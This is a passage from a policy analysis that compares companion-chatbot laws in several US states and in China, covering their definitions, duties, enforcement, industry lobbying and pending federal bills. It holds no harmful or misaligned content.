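The sample app is the easiest case. It would fall outside the New York 2025 and Oregon definitions only if its maker removed every emotional question from the persona's unprompted messages. In Nebraska and Idaho, the maker's best argument against coverage is that the persona is a feature of the gallery.

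New York's 2025 law may not cover the sample assistant, because the assistant may never ask an unprompted emotional question and its maker can cite the exclusion for products designed and marketed for efficiency. The first reason also applies in Oregon, but the second doesn't, because an assistant that discusses divorces as well as spreadsheets doesn't operate "solely" for productivity, as Oregon's exclusion requires. The California and Washington laws probably cover the assistant because of its memory and warmth. In Nebraska and Idaho, coverage could depend on whether the maker offers the assistant in its own app or inside an email program.

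It is unclear whether California's law covers the airline bot, because a customer might use it for more than customer service, though the airline could argue that an apology for a lost suitcase hardly meets a social need. In Washington, the bot's memory and warm apologies could disqualify it from the exclusion. Under New York's 2026 law, coverage depends entirely on whether the bot will discuss topics other than flights.

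California has no exclusion for education, so the maths tutor's coverage depends on whether its encouragement and memory meet a social need. Washington excludes narrowly tailored educational tools in "school or instructional settings" if they are designed solely for specific objectives aligned with a curriculum and don't offer open-ended companionship. A tutor that a teenager uses in her bedroom may not be in an instructional setting. In Nebraska and Idaho, mathematics is probably a "narrow and discrete topic", but a tutor for every school subject would have a weaker case for exclusion. New York's 2026 law would exempt the tutor only if a court accepted tutoring as a form of research or technical assistance and the tutor couldn't discuss anything else.

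The talking bear is a companion in the ordinary sense, but the wording of the laws in Oregon, Nebraska and Idaho gives its maker a real argument that it is a speaker with a voice interface. A court might answer that the legislators did not have in mind a bear designed to be a child's friend. New York's lawmakers dealt with toys separately, passing a five-year moratorium on AI-enabled toys for children, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

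### Companions and assistants overlap

A narrow legal definition of companion chatbots will miss many of the personal conversations people have with AI. Australian children, for example, mostly have these conversations with ordinary assistants. New York's 2025 definition and Oregon's definition both cover the sample app, but it is unclear whether they cover personal conversations with ordinary assistants.

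A broad definition covers ordinary tools because companions and assistants share much of their design. One person can also use the same assistant as a tool and as a confidant in a single day, but a definition that classifies whole products has to put that assistant in one category.

Nebraska and Idaho come closest to a workable definition. Their laws separate chatbots that talk about everything from those that talk about one thing, so they probably cover the sample assistant and leave out the airline bot and the maths tutor. Breadth of topic is easier to test than a relationship, and people rarely confide in a chatbot that only discusses train times. The main weakness is the exclusion for embedded chatbots, which is unrelated to breadth. A state could keep the breadth test and drop that exclusion.

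The effect of a broad definition depends on the duties it triggers. If the definition covers a maths tutoring chatbot, a notice that the tutor is AI may annoy a pupil but does her no harm, and a crisis referral could help her if she mentions suicide. A ban on memory or expressions of warmth, however, could make the tutor teach less well. This suggests using a broad definition for light duties and a narrow one for heavy duties. New York has done roughly the opposite, although the restrictions under its broadest definition apply only to what minors receive.

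### Google and the industry's case for narrow scope

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho were strikingly similar. The bills in every state but Georgia excluded chatbots built into another service, which could exempt products from Google and Meta. Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about the exclusions and Google's role.

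The official record confirms part of this account. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists a Google representative among the supporters at a hearing on 9 February and lists no opponents. The committee added an exclusion for customer service and advanced the bill by eight votes to none. In April the legislature enacted an Act of the same name, with that exclusion, as part of a law that otherwise deals with farm data. Hawaii's governor signed that state's bill on 14 July (Green, 2026, *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*).

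This evidence shows that Google supported the bills and sought changes to at least one, but not that it wrote them, and states often copy each other's laws. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen any model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions.

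The exclusions suit Google's business. Google puts its Gemini assistant inside other products, sells smart speakers, and runs a search engine and an app store. Nebraska and Idaho exclude embedded chatbots and voice devices, and they don't treat search engines or app stores as operators merely for providing access to a chatbot. But both laws probably cover the stand-alone Gemini app, and Google's competitors benefit from the same wording.

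Critics also object to how the bills decide which users count as children. Under some of them, the extra protections apply only to a minor who has an account and whose age the company knows or is reasonably certain of. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, calls such provisions a "technical loophole", because a child may use a free chatbot without registering. Bagchi replies that a company can't verify that a user is a minor without invading the user's privacy. His group argued that even the existing wording in Hawaii's bill could push companies to check ages or collect more data about behaviour.

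Business groups have argued against broad definitions. NetChoice told Hawaii's legislators that their definition of a conversational AI service was too broad, and warned that large incumbents could absorb the resulting costs more easily than other companies. The Business Council of New York State said the bill that became the 2026 law would "effectively ban minors from accessing increasingly essential online and technological tools", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

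A company can keep serving minors if it removes the listed features, so "ban" is too strong. But the council is right that excluding teenagers may be cheaper than rebuilding the product for them. The industry's case is less convincing on embedded chatbots. A teenager who confides in a chatbot inside a messaging app faces much the same risks as one who opens a separate app, and a large platform can afford to comply.

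### Regulating features or kinds of use

New York's 2026 law relies on a list of twelve "unsafe" features, so whether a product counts as a companion matters much less. The list includes claiming to have human emotions, opinions or a relationship with a minor, flattering minors, and encouraging them to keep their conversations with the chatbot secret. Adults can still get these features once the company has checked their age.

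This approach covers the sample assistant without requiring anyone to prove that it is a companion. A company can't avoid the list by changing its advertising or moving the chatbot into another app. Proof is also easier, because an investigator can open an account as a 15-year-old and save what the chatbot writes. If companies find substitutes for the banned features, the attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

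It is hard to define a harmful feature without also covering ordinary ones. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* would have restricted a chatbot's use of "I", "my" and "me". Legislators dropped that rule but made the one on flattery stricter. It originally applied when a chatbot put flattery above the user's safety, but the final law covers flattery of any kind. A tutoring chatbot that tells a discouraged pupil her essay is wonderful may now break the law, and one that writes "I think your second paragraph is stronger" may be offering a forbidden personal opinion.

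The rule on memory could also backfire. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. This would stop a persona from using old secrets to build intimacy, but it would also seem to stop an assistant from taking into account a nut allergy that a 15-year-old had mentioned earlier when it suggests a recipe. More seriously, if the same teenager said on Monday that she had been cutting herself, the chatbot apparently couldn't use that information on Tuesday to respond more carefully. An exception for safety would fix this, and the attorney general may be able to add one through the power to make rules.

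Other drafts include exceptions for harmless friendliness. A bill before the Nebraska Legislature exempted neutral offers of further help and generic encouragement that "does not create an ongoing bond". That exemption would cover the tutor's "Well done", though a court would still have to decide when encouragement creates an ongoing bond.

EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from a privacy group, treats chatbots as products and protects everyone who uses them, so it doesn't need a companion category. It would cover the adults whom New York's feature rules leave out. But a general law has to suit a bank's chatbot as well as a romantic persona, so legislators who wanted specific limits on simulated love would still have to define the term.

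A legislature could instead impose duties based on how a chatbot is being used. Crisis protocols already work this way, since the company must act when a user mentions suicide, whatever she was using the chatbot for. Similar rules could apply when a minor starts a romantic role-play or when someone talks to the chatbot for hours every night. The company behind the sample assistant would then have extra duties during the conversation about the divorce but not during the work on the spreadsheet.

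To apply such rules, the company would have to classify intimate conversations, and it would make mistakes. A teenager rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* could trigger the romance rule, while a deeply attached user who types only a few words a day might never trigger any rule. Dependence also develops over many sessions, so a company could detect it only by recording how the user's behaviour changes. For minors in New York, the twelve-hour limit on using personal information could make that record very difficult to use.

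## What the new laws require and how they have been enforced

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but most of these laws have not yet taken effect. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, say that only those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and expect the other nine to take effect in 2027. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, count more broadly and find 16 laws in 15 states, adding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. They also report that by November, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, so the number of laws will probably grow.

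| State | Status in early December 2026 | Reminders during long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| New York | In force since November 2025; second law starts 1 January 2027 | Every three hours for everyone |
| California | In force since January 2026; new rules for minors start in 2027 | Every three hours for known minors, until the new rules replace this |
| Hawaii | In force | Hourly for minors |
| Oregon | Not in force; starts 1 January 2027 | Every three hours for minors |
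| Washington | Not in force; starts 1 January 2027 | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors |
| Idaho and Nebraska | Not in force; start 1 July 2027 | Every three hours for minors |
| Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island | Not in force; start in 2027 | Every three hours for everyone |
| Georgia | Not in force; starts in 2027 | Every three hours for everyone, hourly for minors |
| Connecticut | Disputed; October 2026 or 2027 | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors |

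Most of the reminder intervals come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Those for Hawaii and for minors in Georgia come from Gluck and Fryc. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 as the start date for Connecticut's Act, while Tobey and colleagues put it in 2027. The Act also covers social media and other subjects, so its parts may start at different times.

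Fraser and colleagues sort the duties in these laws into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep some people and some content off the service. Relational rules govern how the chatbot treats the user over time, and accountability rules require the company to show what it has done. They based the grouping on the first New York and California laws, Australia's code and OpenAI's own policies, but it also fits the laws passed since.

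### Limits on access and content

Most of the state laws protect a child only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a child. A company that never checks ages may therefore have few legal duties to the children who use its product. Colorado and Georgia require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that a feature will produce sexually explicit material.

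California has gone further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. A company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). For app users, the company will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system that gives the user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A parent can enter the child's age once when setting up the phone, and the chatbot company doesn't need to see a passport.

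The signal is less useful for a chatbot people open in a web browser. There, the company must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, under a standard the state attorney general is still writing. The proposed rules accept facial age estimates, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a birthdate the user types in. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy Colorado's draft rules, which would spare companies from building two systems.

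A company that identifies minors and keeps them out avoids nearly all of the requirements of Adam's Law. It only has to check ages and publish how it does so. This rule makes sense for an app that sells sexual role-play, but it also gives makers of milder products a reason to exclude teenagers instead of making the products safer for them.

Fraser and colleagues support age limits for companion chatbots despite the criticism of similar limits on social media. They argue that children lose less than they do under social media limits, because they can still use chatbots that have adequate safeguards. They also want companies to introduce restrictions gradually, since some children already depend on the products and companies have often made big changes without warning.

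Ten of the twelve states give minors extra protection, according to Tobey and colleagues. The exceptions are Rhode Island and New York, though New York's second law will add such protection in January. Companies usually have to take "reasonable measures" to stop their chatbots from producing sexually explicit output for minors, so a single failure doesn't necessarily break the law.

Connecticut's law is stricter. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test, AB 1064, in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors' use. His concern applies to Connecticut's law too, because almost any language model is capable of offering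 a sad teenager something like counselling, and a cautious company may decide not to serve teenagers at all.

### Crisis protocols

All twelve laws require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or talk about self-harm. At a minimum, they must try to detect such messages and refer the user to help, such as the 988 crisis line. MultiState reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the duty to threats against other people, and that Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders.

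Oregon's version is the most demanding. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the company must design using clinical best practices and expertise. Colorado and Georgia also require some form of escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis. The other laws can allow a company to send the same phone number each time.

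Accounts of Adam's Law differ on when a company must contact a parent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong write that if the danger is credible and imminent, the company must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The crisis line option matters for a teenager whose parents are part of the problem, but a company could also use it to comply without telling a parent who would have helped.

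### Rules about the relationship

Disclosure is the most common relational rule. All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, though the timing varies. New York requires a notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. Washington also requires companies to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age, while several other states forbid such claims only when the user is a minor.

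Other rules try to limit what makes a companion chatbot hard to leave. Many states require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from rewarding minors with points for staying longer or discouraging them from seeking help from adults. These rules are easier to test than a general ban on dependence because a single message can be enough to show a breach.

Adam's Law combines most of these ideas. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists outputs that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, including romantic role-play with minors, excessive praise or flattery, and emotionally manipulative messages that foster reliance and isolate the child from friends and family. Persistent memory and push notifications will be off by default for children, and default limits will apply to how long they can chat. Only a parent can change these settings.

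The default settings are the most promising part of the law because they change the product without anyone having to interpret a conversation. With notifications turned off, for example, a persona can't message a 14-year-old at midnight. But a child who told the chatbot last week that she was being bullied will have to explain it again, and the time limit may face the same free speech challenge that stopped Virginia's limit on social media.

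Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's protections for known minors, including the three-hour break reminder. Most of the duties that replace them start on 1 July. Unless the repeal is also delayed, California could have fewer specific rules for children during those six months than it has now.

### Do reminders and referrals work?

There is little direct evidence on whether the reminders these laws require are effective. Fraser and colleagues consider them easy to implement and worth having, but argue from psychological research that they can't do much alone. They point out that some users deliberately set aside what they know about a chatbot to enjoy the conversation. The argument is convincing, but it isn't based on tests of the reminders themselves.

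The three-hour interval between reminders seems too long for most users. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night, or 14 hours a week, never sees one. Hourly reminders for minors are more likely to appear, but a teenager who sees one every evening may soon dismiss it without reading it. A reminder to take a break might work better than a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, because it suggests something to do, but users can ignore that too.

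A crisis referral faces more obstacles. The software must first recognise the danger, and Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI regards reliable detection as the bottleneck. Detection is difficult because suicidal people don't always mention suicide, while a novelist or a worried friend may mention it often. The user then has to act on the referral. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is that ChatGPT urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help. If that is true, the case shows that repeated referrals may achieve little when the conversation continues.

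Referrals could still be useful. Nobody can see how many people called a helpline because a chatbot suggested it, and even a small proportion could matter when more than a million ChatGPT conversations a week concern suicide. Showing a helpline number also takes almost no effort.

Besides referrals, OpenAI's policies include moving a severely distressed user to a less emotive model, alerting parents, and possibly involving emergency services if it can't reach them. Fraser and colleagues find this approach promising because it moves the user away from the relationship that may be causing harm. They also report that users protested when OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotional, and some described a sense of loss. A sudden switch to a colder model during a crisis could feel like rejection, so it should be tested before a legislature requires it.

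### Reports, risk assessments and audits

Under SB 243, companies must start reporting to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on 1 July 2027. According to Perkins Coie, each annual report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and the company's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from producing content about them. The statute, published by the California Legislature, also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, and the office will post the data online without personal information.

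The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company with 50,000 referrals may have more distressed users than one with 500, better detection, or a filter that also flags song lyrics. The reports would be more useful if they included the number of users, the results of detection tests on known messages, and what happened in the conversation after the referral. As another source of evidence, Fraser and colleagues suggest that coroners record whether a person who died by suicide had been using a chatbot.

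Adam's Law will require companies to assess the risks of any new or substantially modified companion that children can use before releasing it. The assessment must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination. Companies must also submit to independent audits of their compliance with the law. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law of its kind with both duties.

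The legislature weakened these provisions before passing them. Successive bill summaries from CalMatters (2026) show that an early version would have had the attorney general publish an annual report on the audits, and a later one would have required auditors to send the attorney general every report within 90 days. In the final version, the attorney general can obtain an audit report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. However, the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, which should discourage outright lies.

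The attorney general may therefore need a reason for suspicion before seeing the audit report, even though the report is the most likely source of one. Parents and researchers won't see it at all. An audit can still improve a product if the company takes the findings seriously, but the public will have to rely on the company's own child safety policy.

Australia's code has some accountability rules that the American laws lack. Fraser and colleagues point out that it covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, as well as chatbot makers. These platforms must require their customers to follow Australian law and offer a way to complain. This could help with small developers who turn a free model into a companion and ignore letters from regulators. Fraser and colleagues consider the Australian approach the most credible of those they compare, and they disclose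 that one of them holds an honorary advisory position with the Australian regulator.

### Who can enforce the laws

The state attorney general enforces New York's 2025 law and can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Fraser and colleagues write that victims can also sue under the law, but Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* says there is no private cause of action. Manatt's account is consistent with the remedies it describes, so a family in New York would probably have to sue under product liability or another existing claim.

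A full year of violations at the maximum daily rate would cost about $5.5 million. That could destroy a company the size of Nomi, which told Australia's regulator it had seven staff. For the maker of a popular general assistant, it would be a minor expense, and the injunction would be the greater threat.

California's SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The fixed sum helps claimants whose losses are real but hard to value in dollars. How much it helps depends on how courts count violations. If each missed reminder counts separately, a teenager who chatted for six hours a day over a summer could claim a large amount, but if courts treat the whole course of conduct as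 one violation, few lawyers would take the case.

Adam's Law gives a narrower right to sue. A child, or a parent acting for the child, must show actual harm, and the California State Senate says the right covers violations of the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful outputs. Families apparently can't sue because a company did a poor risk assessment or skipped an audit. Earlier versions expressly allowed punitive damages, but the final summary doesn't mention them.

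Oregon and Washington will also allow private lawsuits, Washington through its general consumer protection statute. The other states mostly leave enforcement to the attorney general. That protects companies from many small claims, but the law's effect then depends on one office's budget and priorities. Private lawsuits depend instead on whether a case is worth a lawyer's time.

### Enforcement so far

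The new laws have had almost no enforcement. By early December 2026, New York's attorney general had apparently brought no public action under the state's companion law, which had been in force for 13 months. No court appeared to have ruled on a claim under California's SB 243, and no prominent lawsuit rested mainly on it.

Officials have acted in other ways. In December 2025, a month after New York's law took effect, its attorney general and 41 others sent a letter urging 13 companies to add safeguards, as MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025) reports. The recipients included large technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft as well as chatbot specialists. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, the eight state suits against OpenAI and the states' intervention in Character.AI's bankruptcy all relied on other laws.

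Some companies are probably complying, since the first laws mainly require notices and crisis protocols, which a company can add cheaply. But the lack of cases doesn't prove that they are. An investigator would have to use an app for three hours to see whether the reminder appears, and imitate a suicidal user to test the protocol. The best-known deaths also happened before the laws took effect, so those families had to sue on other grounds.

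Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reported in February that technology lawyers expected state enforcement to increase. Enforcement has since increased, but under general consumer laws rather than the new ones. An attorney general who can already seek penalties for deception may see little need to test an unfamiliar statute for a missing pop-up notice. The laws that take effect in 2027 could change this because they prohibit more serious conduct, which is easier to present to a judge as harmful.

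### China's national rules

China has a national law written for human-like AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025. It issued the final measures with four other agencies in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

The draft covered services offered to the public in China that imitate human personality, thinking and communication style, and that interact with users emotionally through text, images, audio or video. As in California, coverage depended on what a service does, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by calling its companion a productivity tool. The draft could also cover a general assistant with a warm tone, depending on how officials interpreted emotional interaction.

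The draft went further on dependence than any of the American laws. It barred companies from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or addicting them. Companies had to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene when they found signs of extreme distress or addiction. The service had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also had to let users leave when they asked, which would rule out a persona that begs them to stay.

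If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, the draft required a human to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. A person can judge an ambiguous message better than a filter, but a service with millions of users would need a large trained staff at all hours. Some users might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew a stranger could join the conversation.

The draft required companies to provide a special mode for minors and to get a guardian's consent before offering them emotional companionship. It would have let guardians receive warnings, block particular characters, limit time and prevent spending. The final measures are stricter on one point, since they bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives. American states list forbidden outputs rather than banning types of companion.

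The draft also required a security assessment when a company launched a human-like service, made major changes to it, or reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments give regulators information about the product that American attorneys general usually get only after an investigation. But Chinese security assessments also serve political control, and the draft banned content that endangers national security as well as content that encourages suicide. Requiring companies to monitor users' emotions is also more dangerous in China because the state can demand the results.

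The measures had been in force for less than five months by early December, and little is publicly known about how officials are enforcing them. China had already used criminal law against a companion app. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind the app Alien Chat to prison for producing obscene material for profit, because its characters had sexual conversations with users. The defendants appealed. The case concerned sexual content, so it gives little idea of how officials will judge users' dependence on chatbots.

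### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress had several chatbot bills before it but appeared not to have enacted any by early December 2026. The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills, on 29 June. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the package included a chatbot bill requiring disclosure, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use, and mental health safeguards, which are rules already common in the states.

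Two more bills had passed a Senate committee by August, according to Gluck and Fryc. Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require companies to tell all users that a chatbot isn't human, while Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would require them to tell minors. Both contain further protections for children. Neither had passed the full Senate by then.

The GUARD Act would go much further than the House package. As introduced, the bill would bar minors from AI companions, require age verification, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. It would also create criminal fines of up to $100,000 for companies whose chatbots solicit minors for sexual conduct or encourage suicide. The bill would protect children from more of the risks than the House package would, but they would also lose more of the benefits.

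A federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could replace state laws. Replacing them would give companies one set of rules, but if the federal law required little more than a notice and a break reminder every three hours, children in California would lose the default settings and audits that Adam's Law requires. Companies with products in every state would benefit from that outcome. They can also fairly complain that Washington requires a reminder every hour and Oregon every three hours, when both serve the same purpose and no evidence shows which interval is better.

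Concern for children has so far hindered federal attempts to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace them. Under the order, the proposed framework should not override state child safety laws. That exception would preserve most of the companion laws' protections for minors, but it is less clear whether it would preserve New York's requirements for notices and crisis protocols for adults.

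Companies have also tried to influence state rules directly. In January 2026 OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media backed a proposed California ballot measure, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It treated everyone under 18 as a child and left out AI systems designed for a narrow topic, much like the laws in Nebraska and Idaho. California's legislature passed Adam's Law on 31 August, and Lecher reports that OpenAI supported it. A company facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths has reasons to welcome clear rules, especially if competitors must follow them too.

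### A general duty of care or targeted safeguards

Fraser and colleagues think all these laws are too narrow. In their view, the main danger is the power a company gains when people depend emotionally on its product, and banning specific outputs doesn't reduce that power. They want a general duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. A company could not show that it had met this duty just by following specific rules.

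They compare this with other areas of law in which people who benefit from someone's reliance on them owe that person something in return. For example, a financial adviser may not sell a trusting client a product just because it earns the highest commission. The sample app's maker might have a similar relationship with a widower who talks to its persona every night. The maker knows far more about him than he knows about the maker, and it can change the app's price or the persona's personality whenever it likes.

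The think tank ITIF favours safeguards aimed at specific risks. Such rules are easier to follow and enforce than a general duty. A company can train its model to comply with a ban on romantic role-play with minors, and a regulator can check the result. Under a general duty, the company may not learn what the law required until a court rules on a death several years later. That uncertainty might lead it to make its assistant cold to everyone.

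But companies can design around targeted rules, for example by replacing points with a persona that sulks. Legislators then have to identify the new technique, gather evidence and amend the law, and by then the company may have switched to another technique. A general duty would cover both designs from the start.

One part of Fraser and colleagues' proposal, a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, resembles ordinary negligence, and the judge in *Garcia* had little difficulty applying it to Character.AI. Putting it in a statute would mainly let a regulator enforce it before someone dies. California nearly did this. According to CalMatters' summaries, an earlier version of Adam's Law imposed a duty to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to a minor, but that duty does not appear in the final summary.

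A duty to act in users' best interests is much more ambitious. It may be in the widower's interest to spend fewer evenings with the persona, or he may need it to get through the year. The company can't easily tell which without studying him closely, and a regulator would find it just as hard to prove that the company had chosen wrongly. Fraser and colleagues suggest that familiar legal ideas such as reasonableness could limit the duty, but they leave the details to future work.

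They also recognise that political pressure can narrow a broad duty. Britain first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms, but pressure for certainty turned it into fairly specific rules, and companies that follow them are protected from liability. Adam's Law seems to have changed in the same way. Australia's Digital Duty of Care, which Parliament passed in November 2026, may soon provide better evidence on whether a regulator can enforce a broader duty.

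A workable law could combine a short list of firm rules for known problems, such as night-time messages to children, with a negligence-style duty of care to cover designs that legislators had not thought of. Companies would still face some uncertainty, but no more than the makers of cars or toys already accept.

### The sample products from 2027

The sample app's maker can avoid much of the new American regulation by excluding minors. In California it would then only need to follow SB 243's rules for all users, check ages and describe how it does so. It could keep the romantic mode, the memory and the unprompted messages for adults. Since it is adults who pay for romance, the maker may not lose much revenue.

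The sample assistant's maker has a harder choice because students are among its most important customers. If California counts the assistant as a companion, as it probably does, the maker must either turn teenagers away or accept all the duties, including risk assessments, audits and limits on memory. The heaviest duties may therefore apply to the product never marketed as a companion. This is defensible because far more children confide in assistants than in companion apps, but most people probably don't expect it from a companion chatbot law.

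| Duty | Sample app, adults only | Sample assistant, open to teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | Notices and a crisis protocol | Same, if the law covers it at all |
| New York, 2026 law | Must check ages before offering the restricted features | Must remove the restricted features for minors |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis protocol, annual reports, and disclosure if users could be misled | Same, if covered |
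| California, Adam's Law | Age checks and a published description of them | Full duties, including risk assessments, audits and protective defaults |
| China's measures | Covered; no virtual partners for minors | Depends on whether officials see its conversations as emotional interaction |
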